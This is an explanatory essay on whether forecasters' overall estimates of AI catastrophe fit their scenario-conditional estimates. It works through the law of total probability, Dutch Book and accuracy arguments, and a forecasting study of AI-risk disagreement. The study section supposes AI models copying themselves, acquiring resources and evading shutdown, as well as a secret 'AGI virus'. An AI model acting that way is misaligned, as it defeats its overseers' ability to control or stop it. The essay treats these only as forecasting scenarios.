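# Does an Overall Estimate of AI Catastrophe Fit the Same Person's Estimates for Particular Scenarios?

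## What is the difference between an overall estimate and an estimate for one scenario?

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is an informal term for a person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the term began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among rationalists, an online community whose members often put numbers on their beliefs. By 2026 it appeared regularly in general news. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer and Nobel laureate.

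People who give an overall estimate often also estimate how likely a catastrophe would be if governments agreed to slow AI development, or if nobody slowed it. Simple arithmetic connects these figures to the overall estimate, so we can ask whether a person's numbers are consistent.

### Probability as a degree of belief

Some probabilities come from counting. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish death records that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. The Cosmos Institute points out that anyone could check his figure by redoing the sums. Nobody can check an estimate of AI catastrophe this way, because the catastrophe will happen once or not at all.

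P(doom) is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly one person believes that something will happen. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* uses 20% as its example. A natural way to read this figure is that the person finds a catastrophe about as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn that holds 20 red balls and 80 white ones. The person doesn't mean that doom has followed in 20% of similar cases.

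The number may not have much thought behind it. Hinton told CNN that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling", which presumably applies to his own 10% to 20%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes how the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock would discipline a forecast, by tying it to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford notes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is that everyone will die. But anyone can compare one person's guesses with each other today, because guesses about related things can contradict each other before events settle any of them.

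### Overall estimates, scenario estimates, weights and partitions

Suppose a researcher, Anna, thinks there is a 31% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. This is her *overall estimate*, the probability of catastrophe without assuming any particular scenario, written P(D). In making it, she has already considered everything that might happen before then, including treaties, technical breakthroughs and bankrupt companies, and weighted each by how likely she thinks it is.

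Anna also thinks that if the leading countries agree on a coordinated slowdown of AI development, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. That is a *scenario estimate*, the probability of catastrophe given that a named scenario occurs. Its symbol is P(D|S), where the vertical bar means "given". To make this estimate, she considers only the futures with such a slowdown and judges what share of them end in catastrophe. She can do this without expecting a slowdown, just as a person can consistently hold a scenario estimate of 90% for a scenario he considers almost impossible.

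How likely Anna finds the slowdown itself is a separate number, the *scenario weight*, written P(S). Hers is 30%.

A *partition* is a list of scenarios of which exactly one must occur. "A coordinated slowdown by 2035" and "no coordinated slowdown by 2035" form a partition. "A coordinated slowdown" and "solved alignment" (success in getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) don't, because both could happen, or neither. Someone who wants to use both ideas needs four scenarios: both happen, only the slowdown happens, only alignment is solved, or neither happens.

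### A case with two scenarios

Anna gives a coordinated slowdown a weight of 30%, so the absence of one has a weight of 70%. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% with a slowdown and at 40% without. Her overall estimate then has to be

0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.03 + 0.28 = 0.31, or 31%.

The same sum is easier to see as a count. Imagine 1,000 futures, spread out in proportion to Anna's beliefs:

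| | Futures | Share ending in catastrophe | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated slowdown | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| No coordinated slowdown | 700 | 40% | 280 |
| All futures | 1,000 | 31% | 310 |

Every future falls in exactly one of the two upper rows. This is necessary because the total would count a future twice if it were in both rows and miss it if it were in neither.

The general rule, called the *law of total probability*, is that the overall estimate equals the sum of each scenario weight times its scenario estimate when the scenarios form a partition. The overall estimate therefore can't be lower than the lowest scenario estimate or higher than the highest. A set of probabilities is *coherent* if it obeys the rules of probability, including this one, and *incoherent* otherwise. Someone whose estimates break this rule can end up accepting a set of bets that loses money whatever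 happens.

The plain average of 10% and 40%, which is 25%, would be Anna's overall estimate only if she thought a slowdown was as likely as not. It is also easy to confuse 28% with 40%. Anna thinks there is a 28% chance that no slowdown happens *and* a catastrophe follows (280 futures out of 1,000), and a 40% chance of catastrophe *if* no slowdown happens (280 out of 700).

The check tests whether the overall estimate, scenario estimates and scenario weights that one person holds at one time obey the law of total probability. It does not test whether any of them is true. Someone who answered 0.1% with a slowdown, without one and overall would pass, as would someone who answered 99% all three times.

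### Why people give scenario estimates at all

A government deciding whether to negotiate a slowdown would get little use from Anna's overall estimate of 31%, but it could use her scenario estimates of 10% and 40%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on extinction risk from AI, includes this among his complaints about p(doom) in a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*. He writes that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the probability of catastrophe given what people do. One commenter under the post, who thinks about how to prevent AI systems from taking over, most values probabilities of a bad outcome given some facts about how misaligned the systems are and some strategy for reducing the risk. An overall figure is too coarse to help the commenter decide which kind of world to work on.

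Anna's 10% is her estimate of the probability of catastrophe if she *learns* that a slowdown has happened. A world with a slowdown probably also has worried governments and cooperative companies, which would lower the risk by themselves. Her estimate for a slowdown that somebody imposed from outside, called an *interventional estimate*, could well be higher than 10%.

Scenario estimates also show where two people disagree. Yudkowsky objects that people with the same p(doom) "may have wildly different models", and it takes very little to build an example. Give Anna two colleagues:

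| | Weight of a slowdown | Risk with a slowdown | Risk without | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% | 10% | 40% | 31% |
| Boris | 70% | 10% | 80% | 31% |
| Clara | 80% | 10% | 40% | 16% |

Anna and Boris would report the same p(doom), so they might not notice that they disagree. Boris thinks an unslowed race is twice as deadly as Anna does, and he has far more faith in diplomacy. Clara's overall figure is about half of Anna's, but the two differ only about politics, not about the danger of the technology. The post describes how hard the problem is and how competently humanity will handle it as "fairly different questions". It recommends giving one figure for the risk if superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans across the board) is built soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, and another for the risk all things considered.

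Another commenter would replace the usual question with "What would change your p(doom)?" A person can answer that directly with scenario estimates. If the leading countries signed a slowdown agreement tomorrow, Anna's figure would fall from 31% to 10%. If she learned that no agreement would ever come, it would rise to 40%. The fall of 21 points is larger than the rise of 9, but she thinks it is less likely (30% against 70%), so the two cancel when weighted by probability (0.30 × 21 = 0.70 × 9 = 6.3). They cancel because her overall estimate obeys the law of total probability. Anyone whose estimate does so can't expect news to raise or lower it on average.

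One commenter in that discussion sees a stated probability as a summary of a person's thoughts, and thinks calculating with it is about as sensible as performing grammatical operations on the last sentence of an essay. This is a fair objection to relying heavily on someone's off-the-cuff 31%, but a weaker one to comparing several of their figures, since two summaries of the same thinking shouldn't contradict each other. Another commenter, who disagrees with the first, considers being able to check numbers against each other a main reason for having them.

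### Conditions that drop out of quoted figures

Comparing a person's overall and scenario estimates requires knowing which is which, but people use "p(doom)" for both. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a chart of published estimates, warns that p(doom) "is not one quantity", because the figures differ in what counts as doom, over what period and under what conditions. Sound figures can look contradictory if they cover different events or periods. A missing condition is a more basic problem, because it makes a scenario estimate look like an overall one.

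People often leave out the condition that somebody builds advanced AI. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a set of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, abbreviates "probability of doom given AGI" to P(doom). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can.) The estimate given AGI and the overall estimate can differ widely. The 2023 essay *P(doom|AGI) is high* keeps the condition in its title and puts the figure at about 90%. In the comments, its author is "reasonably optimistic that we can just stop building AGI" and adds that without AGI there will be no doom. On that view, the overall estimate is 0.9 times the probability that somebody builds AGI. If that probability were 50%, the overall estimate would be 45%.

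The other common condition is that nobody changes course. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told Greenberg (2025), in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, that building superhuman AI soon would be "a death sentence" if people used anything remotely like modern methods and today's understanding. In *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) likewise expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with current methods, but they think a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert it. Readers who remember only the warning about extinction will mistake a claim about one scenario for an overall prediction. The expert estimates in a chart that Scribner reproduces, which run from 12.8% to 21.5% for different kinds of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, are also conditional,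 applying "under the current business path".

The clearest example with numbers comes from *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a 2025 debate about banning superintelligence. The host, Shapira, asked Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, for his p(doom) on the assumption that AI would just play out with no additional regulation. Ball said "0.01% or something like that". Shapira then asked Tegmark, an MIT professor, for his p(doom) without stating an assumption. Tegmark supplied one, saying that if the United States continued to have nothing like the FDA (its drug regulator) for AI, it was "definitely over 90% that we lose control". Shapira replied "0.1% versus 90%", which multiplied Ball's figure by ten and left out both conditions.

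About ten minutes later, Tegmark said that his figure of over 90% "was if we do no regulation". He was "actually quite optimistic", because he doubted that China would allow a race to a superintelligence that nobody could control. These statements would seem contradictory to anyone who had recorded 90% as his overall estimate, but they are consistent because the figure applies only to the scenario without regulation. Suppose he put the risk under strong regulation at 5%, a figure invented for this example. With the unregulated estimate held at 90%, his overall estimate would be 73% if he thought that scenario was 80% likely, and 22% if he thought it was 20% likely. Leaving out the condition probably matters less for Ball's estimate of 0.01%, because there is very little of this particular risk for regulation to remove.

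People sometimes add a condition when they repeat an estimate. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put it at ">10% within the next decade". Harford quotes those words, which contain no condition. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported the same statement as a 10% chance "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's overall estimate is above 10% and already includes the chance that safeguards arrive and work. In Maxwell's version, 10% is the risk only in the scenario without proper safeguards, so anyone who gives that estimate and thinks that proper safeguards are possible and would help must have an overall estimate below 10%.

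## Where does the law of total probability put the overall figure?

For a partition into any finite number of scenarios, S₁, S₂ and so on up to Sₙ, the law of total probability is

P(D) = P(S₁) × P(D|S₁) + P(S₂) × P(D|S₂) + … + P(Sₙ) × P(D|Sₙ).

The proof uses only *additivity* and the definition of conditional probability. Additivity means that if two events can't both happen, the probability that either happens is the sum of their probabilities. The conditional probability of D given S is defined as P(D|S) = P(D and S) / P(S), provided P(S) is above zero.

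Exactly one of the scenarios S₁ to Sₙ will occur, so any catastrophe will happen in exactly one of them. By additivity, P(D) is therefore the sum of the probabilities P(D and S) for each scenario S. By the definition of conditional probability, each P(D and S) equals P(S) × P(D|S), which gives the law. A scenario with a weight of zero adds nothing to the sum, whatever estimate a person attaches to it, because a catastrophe in that scenario can't be more likely than the scenario itself.

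Anna could, for example, split her second scenario according to whether anyone solves alignment:

| | Weight | Risk of catastrophe | Weight × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| No slowdown, alignment solved | 35% | 20% | 7% |
| No slowdown, alignment not solved | 35% | 60% | 21% |
| Total | 100% | | 31% |

The last two rows add up to 28%, as the single row for "no slowdown" did before, so the overall estimate stays at 31%.

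### The range test and the exact test

The overall estimate is this sum, so it can't fall outside the range of the scenario estimates, whatever the weights are. If every scenario estimate were replaced with the highest one, the sum couldn't fall, and it would equal that highest estimate because the weights add up to 1. The overall estimate therefore can't be above the highest scenario estimate. Replacing every estimate with the lowest one shows in the same way that it can't be below the lowest.

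This gives a *range test*, which compares the overall estimate with the lowest and highest scenario estimates and needs no weights. The *exact test* compares the overall estimate with the weighted sum of the scenario estimates, so it requires every weight. Suppose two more colleagues, Daniel and Emma, agree with Anna that the risk is 10% with a slowdown and 40% without one. Daniel's overall estimate is 50%, and he has never said how likely he thinks a slowdown is. Emma's overall estimate is 35%, and she gives a slowdown a weight of 30%, as Anna does.

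| | Overall estimate | Range test (10% to 40%) | Exact test (weight 30%) | Weight that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 31% | passes | passes | 30% |
| Emma | 35% | passes | fails | about 17% |
| Daniel | 50% | fails | no weight stated | none |

The last column comes from solving the sum for the weight. With these two scenario estimates, the overall estimate is 40% minus 30 points times the weight of a slowdown. Daniel's 50% would require a weight of minus one third. Since a probability can't be negative, no opinion about diplomacy, however gloomy, can make his figures consistent. Emma's figures would be consistent if she thought a slowdown about half as likely as she says, so someone who didn't know her weight would see no inconsistency.

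Failing the range test is therefore conclusive, while passing it proves very little. How little depends on the list of scenarios. In Anna's three-way list the estimates run from 10% to 60%, and Daniel's 50% would pass. Merging scenarios narrows the range, because the estimate for a merged scenario is an average of the estimates for its parts. So if someone has given estimates for a coarse list as well as a fine one, the coarse list makes the sharper range test. (If the scenarios overlap, or some are missing, only looser bounds remain.)

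### Why the numbers have to obey the law

The proof assumes additivity and the definition of conditional probability, and Daniel might ask why his probabilities should satisfy either. The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti answered this question in the 1920s and 1930s with an argument about bets. *Quantum-Bayesian Coherence* (Fuchs and Schack, 2009) gives a compact version. A person's probability for an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Anna's price for a ticket on catastrophe is 31 cents.

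Additivity follows because a ticket on "catastrophe with a slowdown" and a ticket on "catastrophe without one" together pay exactly what a plain catastrophe ticket pays. Anna prices the pair at 3 + 28 = 31 cents, the same as the single ticket. If her prices differed, someone could sell her whichever she priced higher, buy the other from her and keep the difference.

Scenario estimates need a different kind of ticket, the called-off bet. It works like an ordinary ticket if the scenario occurs and is refunded if it doesn't. *Discovering Early de Finetti’s Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* (Baratgin, 2021) reports that de Finetti described such a bet in a manuscript of September 1928. In his example, a man who bets that a coin will show heads if he throws it, and then doesn't throw it, can't claim to have won. In lectures a few years later, de Finetti used a bet on which team will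 win a football match, void if the match is a draw.

Anna would pay 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a catastrophe, with the bet called off and her money refunded if there is no slowdown. Fuchs and Schack split this ticket into two ordinary ones. One pays $1 if there is both a slowdown and a catastrophe (3 cents). The other replaces the refund by paying 10 cents if there is no slowdown (70% of 10 cents, or 7 cents). Together they cost 10 cents, the same as the original ticket. In general, the price of the called-off ticket equals the total price of the other two only if P(D and S) = P(S) × P(D|S), which is the definition used in the proof. De Finetti derived the same equation in a lecture published in 1937. He wrote down the gains from three bets (on the condition, on both events, and on the other event given the condition) in each of the three possible outcomes, and showed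 that unless the equation holds, an opponent can choose stakes that win in all three.

### What an opponent can do with 50%, 10% and 40%

Daniel's opponent sells him a $1 ticket on catastrophe for 50 cents. He also buys two called-off tickets on catastrophe from Daniel, one for 10 cents that counts only with a slowdown and one for 40 cents that counts only without. Daniel's own estimates make all three prices fair. The opponent's gains, in cents, are:

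| | Ticket he sold at 50 | Ticket he bought at 10 | Ticket he bought at 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown, catastrophe | −50 | +90 | off | +40 |
| Slowdown, no catastrophe | +50 | −10 | off | +40 |
| No slowdown, catastrophe | −50 | off | +60 | +10 |
| No slowdown, no catastrophe | +50 | off | −40 | +10 |

Exactly one of the called-off tickets will be in force, so together they pay the same as a full catastrophe ticket. The opponent has sold a full ticket for 50 cents and bought back its equivalent for 10 or 40 cents, depending on which one is in force. He doesn't need to know how likely Daniel thinks a slowdown is, which is why the range test works without weights. If Daniel's overall estimate had been below 10% instead of above 40%, the opponent would have made the opposite trades.

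Emma's 35% is harder to exploit. The same three trades earn the opponent 25 cents if there is a slowdown but lose him 5 cents if there isn't. He therefore also sells Emma a ticket that pays 30 cents if a slowdown happens. He can price it only because she has given a slowdown a weight of 30%, which makes 9 cents a fair price. He now makes 25 + 9 − 30 = 4 cents with a slowdown and −5 + 9 = 4 cents without one. This sure gain equals the gap between the 35% she states and the 31% that follows from her other figures.

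A *Dutch Book* is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side. De Finetti called degrees of belief coherent if nobody can make a Dutch Book against them. The definition needs a small change when bets can be called off, because a person whose bets are all off loses nothing. *Interpreting connexive principles in coherence-based probability logic* (2021) requires that, leaving aside the case where every bet is off, no finite combination of the bets wins in every outcome or loses in every outcome. The change makes no difference for Daniel and Emma, because the plain catastrophe ticket is never called off.

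A Dutch Book is possible only against someone who breaks the rule. *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2021) proves this for bets on a condition, on an event together with that condition, and on the event given the condition. A Dutch Book exists exactly when the probability of the event and condition together differs from the probability of the condition times the probability of the event given the condition. More generally, Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955 that no finite set of bets at a coherent person's prices can guarantee a loss. No opponent can therefore be sure of making Anna lose unless he knows something she doesn't.

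The size of the sure gain can also measure how inconsistent a set of figures is. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses it to grade AI forecasters, calculating the profit a trader could make from their answers whatever the outcome.

### Objections to the betting argument

Daniel can protect himself by refusing to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* accepts this and concludes that the trouble with incoherence can't be that it will lead to losses. Many defenders of these arguments, following remarks by Ramsey, say the bookmaker only makes a contradiction visible. Even if Daniel never bets, he values a dollar to be paid in the event of catastrophe at 50 cents when he thinks about catastrophe directly, and at no more than 40 cents when he thinks about it one scenario at a time.

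The philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that the same reasoning seems to show that people ought to be incoherent, because an opponent who reversed every trade in the table would give Daniel a sure gain of 40 or 10 cents. Hájek's answer is to let people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Then Anna, like anyone else, can also accept a set of bets that is certain to make her money, for instance by buying underpriced tickets. Only incoherent people can face a sure loss from bets they consider fair or better.

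A harder problem is that *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) prices a set of bets at the sum of the individual prices, as the argument requires, but people needn't value bets that way. In the Stanford entry's example, someone has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He might take either of two $2 bets but sensibly refuse to take both. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz likewise doubts that an incoherent person who cares about the net result of all her transactions ought to make every trade in the set. Small stakes help, since losing 40 cents wouldn't leave the man without his bus fare, but anyone who uses a Dutch Book argument still has to assume that values add up, at least roughly, over the sums in question.

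Incoherence is sometimes excusable. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, a sensible person could be less than certain of it, even though the probability axioms, read strictly, require certainty about every necessary truth. The Stanford entry expresses doubt that rationality requires people to root out such inconsistencies. That is a good defence for a mathematician, but it doesn't help Daniel much because his mistake takes a few seconds of arithmetic to find.

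Fuchs and Schack raise a different doubt. They hold that a conditional probability has meaning only if somebody could actually settle a called-off bet on it, so the law has no force where the condition will never come to light. They have in mind measurements in quantum physics that nobody performs. A slowdown agreed by 2035 would be public knowledge, so Anna's scenarios meet even their standard. "Solved alignment" could be more troublesome if nobody could ever verify that a system's goals were the intended ones. However, their standard seems too strict for ordinary purposes, because people have opinions about what follows from things they can never check, and those opinions can conflict.

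### Bets on extinction

If the catastrophe is human extinction, the ticket in the argument pays $1 when nobody can spend it. Daniel could believe that extinction has a 50% chance and still refuse to pay a cent for it, so his price would no longer indicate his belief.

The usual way around this is to pay the pessimist first. The economics site Econlib (2012) suggested that people who expected US government bonds to become worthless take $1 from someone who disagreed and repay perhaps $2 twelve years later if the disaster hadn't come. The economist Bryan Caplan later made such a bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan (2017) reported paying $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes a second bet, in which he paid Greg Colburn $250 and will receive $500 on the same date if he wins.

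In effect, Yudkowsky sold Caplan a ticket on survival, and the argument against Daniel also works with tickets of that kind. His estimates imply survival probabilities of 50% overall, 90% with a slowdown and 60% without. The opponent buys a $1 survival ticket from Daniel for 50 cents and sells him two others, one for 90 cents that is called off if there is no slowdown and one for 60 cents that is called off if there is. As before, the opponent gains 40 cents with a slowdown and 10 cents without. Both pay for their tickets at the start, and the opponent refunds the called-off ticket in 2035. If extinction comes after that, neither owes the other anything.

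Real prices for such bets are still a poor guide to belief, because they also depend on interest. If Yudkowsky could earn nothing on his $100, the terms would be fair to someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 50%. If he could earn 2% a year above inflation, the money would grow to about $129 by 2030, and the terms would be fair at a risk of about 35%. Prices also depend on trust, and Econlib suggests a repayment of $2 if the pessimist puts up collateral and maybe $4 if he doesn't. Interest lowers all three of Daniel's prices in the same proportion, so his opponent is still certain to gain, though by less, as long as the refunds also carry interest.

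### The accuracy argument

Another argument for coherence is based not on money but on how far a person's probabilities are from the truth. The usual measure is the Brier score. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty for a probability is the square of its distance from that value. If there is a catastrophe, the penalty for Daniel's overall estimate is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. De Finetti extended the idea to conditional forecasts, which incur a penalty only if their condition holds, so Daniel's 10% incurs none if there is no slowdown. *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) gives the formula.

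By that formula, a rival who says 44% overall, 16% with a slowdown and 46% without does better than Daniel whatever happens:

| | Daniel's penalty (50%, 10%, 40%) | Rival's penalty (44%, 16%, 46%) |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown, catastrophe | 1.060 | 1.019 |
| Slowdown, no catastrophe | 0.260 | 0.219 |
| No slowdown, catastrophe | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| No slowdown, no catastrophe | 0.410 | 0.405 |

The rival's figures are coherent if a slowdown is given a weight of about 7%. Daniel can tell before 2100 that they are closer to the truth than his.

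*Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a general version of this result that covers the Brier score and many others. The theorem requires that the score change without jumps as the probability changes, and that people expect their best score from reporting the probability they actually hold. For every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set then scores better in every outcome, while no set scores better than a coherent one in every outcome. The theorem also applies to Emma's estimates. If her weight is scored too, she would do better in every outcome with 33.1% overall, 11.9% and 41.9% for the two scenarios and a weight of 29.4%. The improvement is less than a thousandth of a point, which seems proportionate to a discrepancy of four percentage points.

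This argument doesn't depend on a bookmaker, the bus fare or winnings that nobody could spend, but it still relies on addition, now of penalties. The philosopher Ben Levinstein objects that how much a belief matters can depend on how the world turns out. If the weights on the penalties vary in that way, the proof fails.

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson have raised an objection that applies more directly to Daniel. Suppose he has excellent evidence for the 10% and only a hunch about the rest. Adopting the rival's 16% would mean disregarding that evidence. Any set of figures that beats his in all four outcomes has to change the 10%. If the 10% stayed the same, only a change to the overall estimate could affect his score when there is a slowdown, and no change to the 50% improves the score both with a catastrophe and without one. The same reasoning applies to his other two figures. So Daniel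 can't use the accuracy argument to decide which figure to correct. If he trusts both scenario estimates, he can keep them and lower the overall estimate to somewhere between 10% and 40%. That wouldn't beat his old figures in every outcome, but no other set would then beat his new ones in every outcome.

### Infinitely many scenarios

The range rule can fail if the list of scenarios is infinite. The proof used additivity to break the probability of catastrophe into parts, one for each scenario. Applying additivity for two events repeatedly covers any finite number of parts, but not infinitely many. To cover those, probability theorists usually assume *countable additivity*, which extends the sum to infinite lists. De Finetti refused to require it, partly because it rules out spreading belief evenly over all the whole numbers. The probabilities should add up to 1, but their total is infinite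 if every number gets the same positive probability and zero if every number gets zero.

Schervish and colleagues use an example by Lester Dubins to show what can happen without countable additivity. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of 50% and there are infinitely many scenarios, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The 50% for futures with a catastrophe is divided among the scenarios, with 1/4 on scenario 1, 1/8 on scenario 2, 1/16 on scenario 3 and so on. The 50% for futures without one is spread so evenly that each scenario gets zero. Anyone who learns which scenario has occurred must then be certain of a catastrophe, because the safe futures in that scenario have zero probability. The estimate for every scenario is therefore 100%, even though the overall estimate is 50%.

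Statisticians call a set of probabilities *non-conglomerable* when the overall figure falls outside the range of the conditional ones, as it does here. The range rule fails because the scenarios' weights (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on) add up to only one half. No finite set of bets can guarantee a profit against someone who bets by these figures, so they are coherent by de Finetti's definition. However, an opponent who could place infinitely many bets at once would be sure to win 50 cents for every dollar staked on catastrophe.

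Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in 1984 that every probability without countable additivity has this defect for some infinite list of scenarios. The defect never occurs for a finite list, where the proof needs only ordinary additivity. Splitting the future by the year in which somebody first builds AGI can take as few as 76 scenarios, namely "by the end of 2026", each year from 2027 to 2100, and "after 2100 or never".

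## How often do forecasters break the rule?

Daniel and Emma are invented. Finding out how often real forecasters make the same mistakes requires collecting several related estimates from each person and doing the arithmetic. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, did this for AI catastrophe in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) describes the study, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the paper as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* in 2025.

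The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger. The 11 in the "concerned" group were experts on AI or its risks. The 11 in the "skeptic" group were two such experts and nine superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. For eight weeks they read background material and argued with each other online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. At the end, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the skeptics. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse so deep that the world economy or population stays tiny for at least a million years.

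The main purpose was to find *cruxes*, events whose occurrence would change people's minds about the risk. Most of the 37 candidates would happen or fail to happen by 2030. For each one, participants stated three numbers: their overall estimate, the weight of the event, and their scenario estimate if the event occurred. The institute didn't ask for the risk if the event failed to occur, because the other three numbers determine it:

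risk without the event = (overall estimate − weight × risk with the event) / (1 − weight).

If this implied estimate is below 0% or above 100%, the three numbers are inconsistent. In the institute's example, Alice has a 10% chance of getting out of her afternoon meeting by 5:30 and, if she does, a 50% chance of leaving work on time, so her overall chance of leaving on time is at least 5%. Anyone who puts that overall chance at 1% has an implied estimate of about −4% for her leaving on time if the meeting runs past 5:30.

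Participants supplied 647 sets of three numbers, about 29 each. When a set broke the law of total probability, the institute asked the participant to revise it. Six sets remained incoherent, because the participant either declined to revise them or revised them unsuccessfully, and the institute dropped them. It also dropped seven sets with an implied estimate of exactly 0% or 100%. These obey the law, but Rosenberg and colleagues thought them too extreme to be intentional. An implied 0%, for instance, would mean that no AI catastrophe could happen by 2100 unless the event happened first. In total, the institute dropped 13 sets (2%), of which six (0.9%) broke the law.

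Four of the dropped sets came from a single question about other forecasters' future opinions, which the institute labelled "Supers changing minds". Such a question could easily lead to inconsistent estimates. A sceptic with an overall estimate of 0.1% might assume that other superforecasters would have good reason if they became worried, and put the risk in that case at 3%. If he also thinks there is a 10% chance that they will become worried, that scenario alone contributes 0.3%, three times his overall estimate.

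### Five participants' figures

The institute published some participants' numbers and reasoning under aliases. Two of its questions produced especially large disagreements. One was whether, by 2070, the world economy would in some year be at least 15% larger than in any earlier year. The other was whether, by the end of 2030, the testing organisation METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

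| | Event | Overall estimate | Weight of event | Risk with event | Implied risk without | Highest weight that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent | Rapid growth | 30% | 35% | 60% | 13.9% | 50% |
| Stella | Rapid growth | 10% | 52% | 1% | 19.8% | 91% |
| Ume | Dangerous abilities | 60% | 6% | 3% | 64% | 41% |
| Gus | Dangerous abilities | 0.5% | 3.5% | 5% | 0.34% | 10% |
| Kim | Dangerous abilities | 0.02% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.015% | 0.4% |

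For Vincent, futures with rapid growth contribute 0.35 × 60 = 21 percentage points of risk and the others contribute 0.65 × 13.9 = 9, for a total of 30%. For Stella, the contributions are 0.5 and 9.5 points, for a total of 10%. Both forecasters belong to the concerned group and both sets of estimates are coherent, but rapid growth raises Vincent's estimate of the risk and lowers Stella's. Vincent takes rapid growth as a sign that AI has become powerful, and so more dangerous. Stella points out that the question counts only output from AI under human control, so such growth would be evidence that people can control very capable systems. The concerned group split six to five, with the majority on Stella's side.

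Ume's figures look stranger. Ume's estimate would fall from 60% to 3% if an AI were proven able to copy itself and evade shutdown, though most people would expect such proof to raise the risk. Ume doubts that anyone would test these abilities in a sufficiently open environment, and thinks a system that did demonstrate them would most likely be an aligned one showing what it could do, with no further plan. The figures are still consistent. At a probability of 6%, the event contributes only 0.06 × 3 = 0.18 points to the overall 60%, so the risk must average about 64% across the other 94% of futures to supply the remaining 59.82 points.

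The last column gives the highest weight at which each participant's overall and scenario estimates would still fit together. Above that weight, Gus and Kim, the two sceptics, would break the rule because the scenario alone would contribute more risk than their overall estimate allows. Ume and Stella would break it because the futures without the scenario would need a risk above 100%. For example, if Ume gave the scenario a 50% probability instead of 6%, the other half of the futures would have to supply 58.5 of the 60 points of risk, which implies a risk of 117% in those futures.

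### Why low estimates break easily

Kim had the least room for error. Kim's estimate would rise from 0.02% to 5% if the event in the question about dangerous abilities happened, because an "AGI virus" working in secret seemed "incredibly scary". Kim gave the event a 0.1% chance, so it contributes 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 percentage points, a quarter of Kim's total risk. At a 1% chance, it would have contributed 0.05 points, two and a half times the total. Kim's figures are therefore coherent with a 0.1% chance but not with a 1% chance, a difference most people would hardly notice for an event like this.

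A scenario estimate can't exceed the overall estimate divided by the scenario's weight. If a scenario has a weight of 25%, someone with an overall estimate of 20% can put the risk in that scenario as high as 80%, while someone with an overall estimate of 0.1% can't go above 0.4%. The most sceptical participants finished at one in a million, so their estimate for a scenario with a weight of 1% couldn't exceed one in ten thousand. One of them described "endlessly arguing with myself over the appropriate number of zeroes", and another had typed one in ten million by mistake, meaning one in a million.

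Coherent figures can still contain mistakes. Kim wrote that the event would raise the risk of disaster about a hundredfold, which would mean an increase from 0.02% to about 2%. But Kim entered 5%, which is 250 times the starting figure. If "disaster" meant the same catastrophe in both places, either the written multiple or the 5% was careless, but the audit couldn't have caught the mistake because 2% and 5% are both consistent with Kim's other figures.

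### What a failure rate of 2% means

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded, perhaps rightly, that 2% "seems consistent with people who know what they're doing" and made a few honest mistakes. But the figure is a poor measure of how often people break the rule unprompted, because the institute counted failures after it had pointed them out and asked for revisions. It didn't report how many sets failed at first, but the number must be at least six and could be much higher. Participants also corrected some estimates on their own. One sceptic raised an estimate after realising that any future revision would almost certainly be upward, and two lowered theirs after a step-by-step calculation gave a smaller figure than the direct one.

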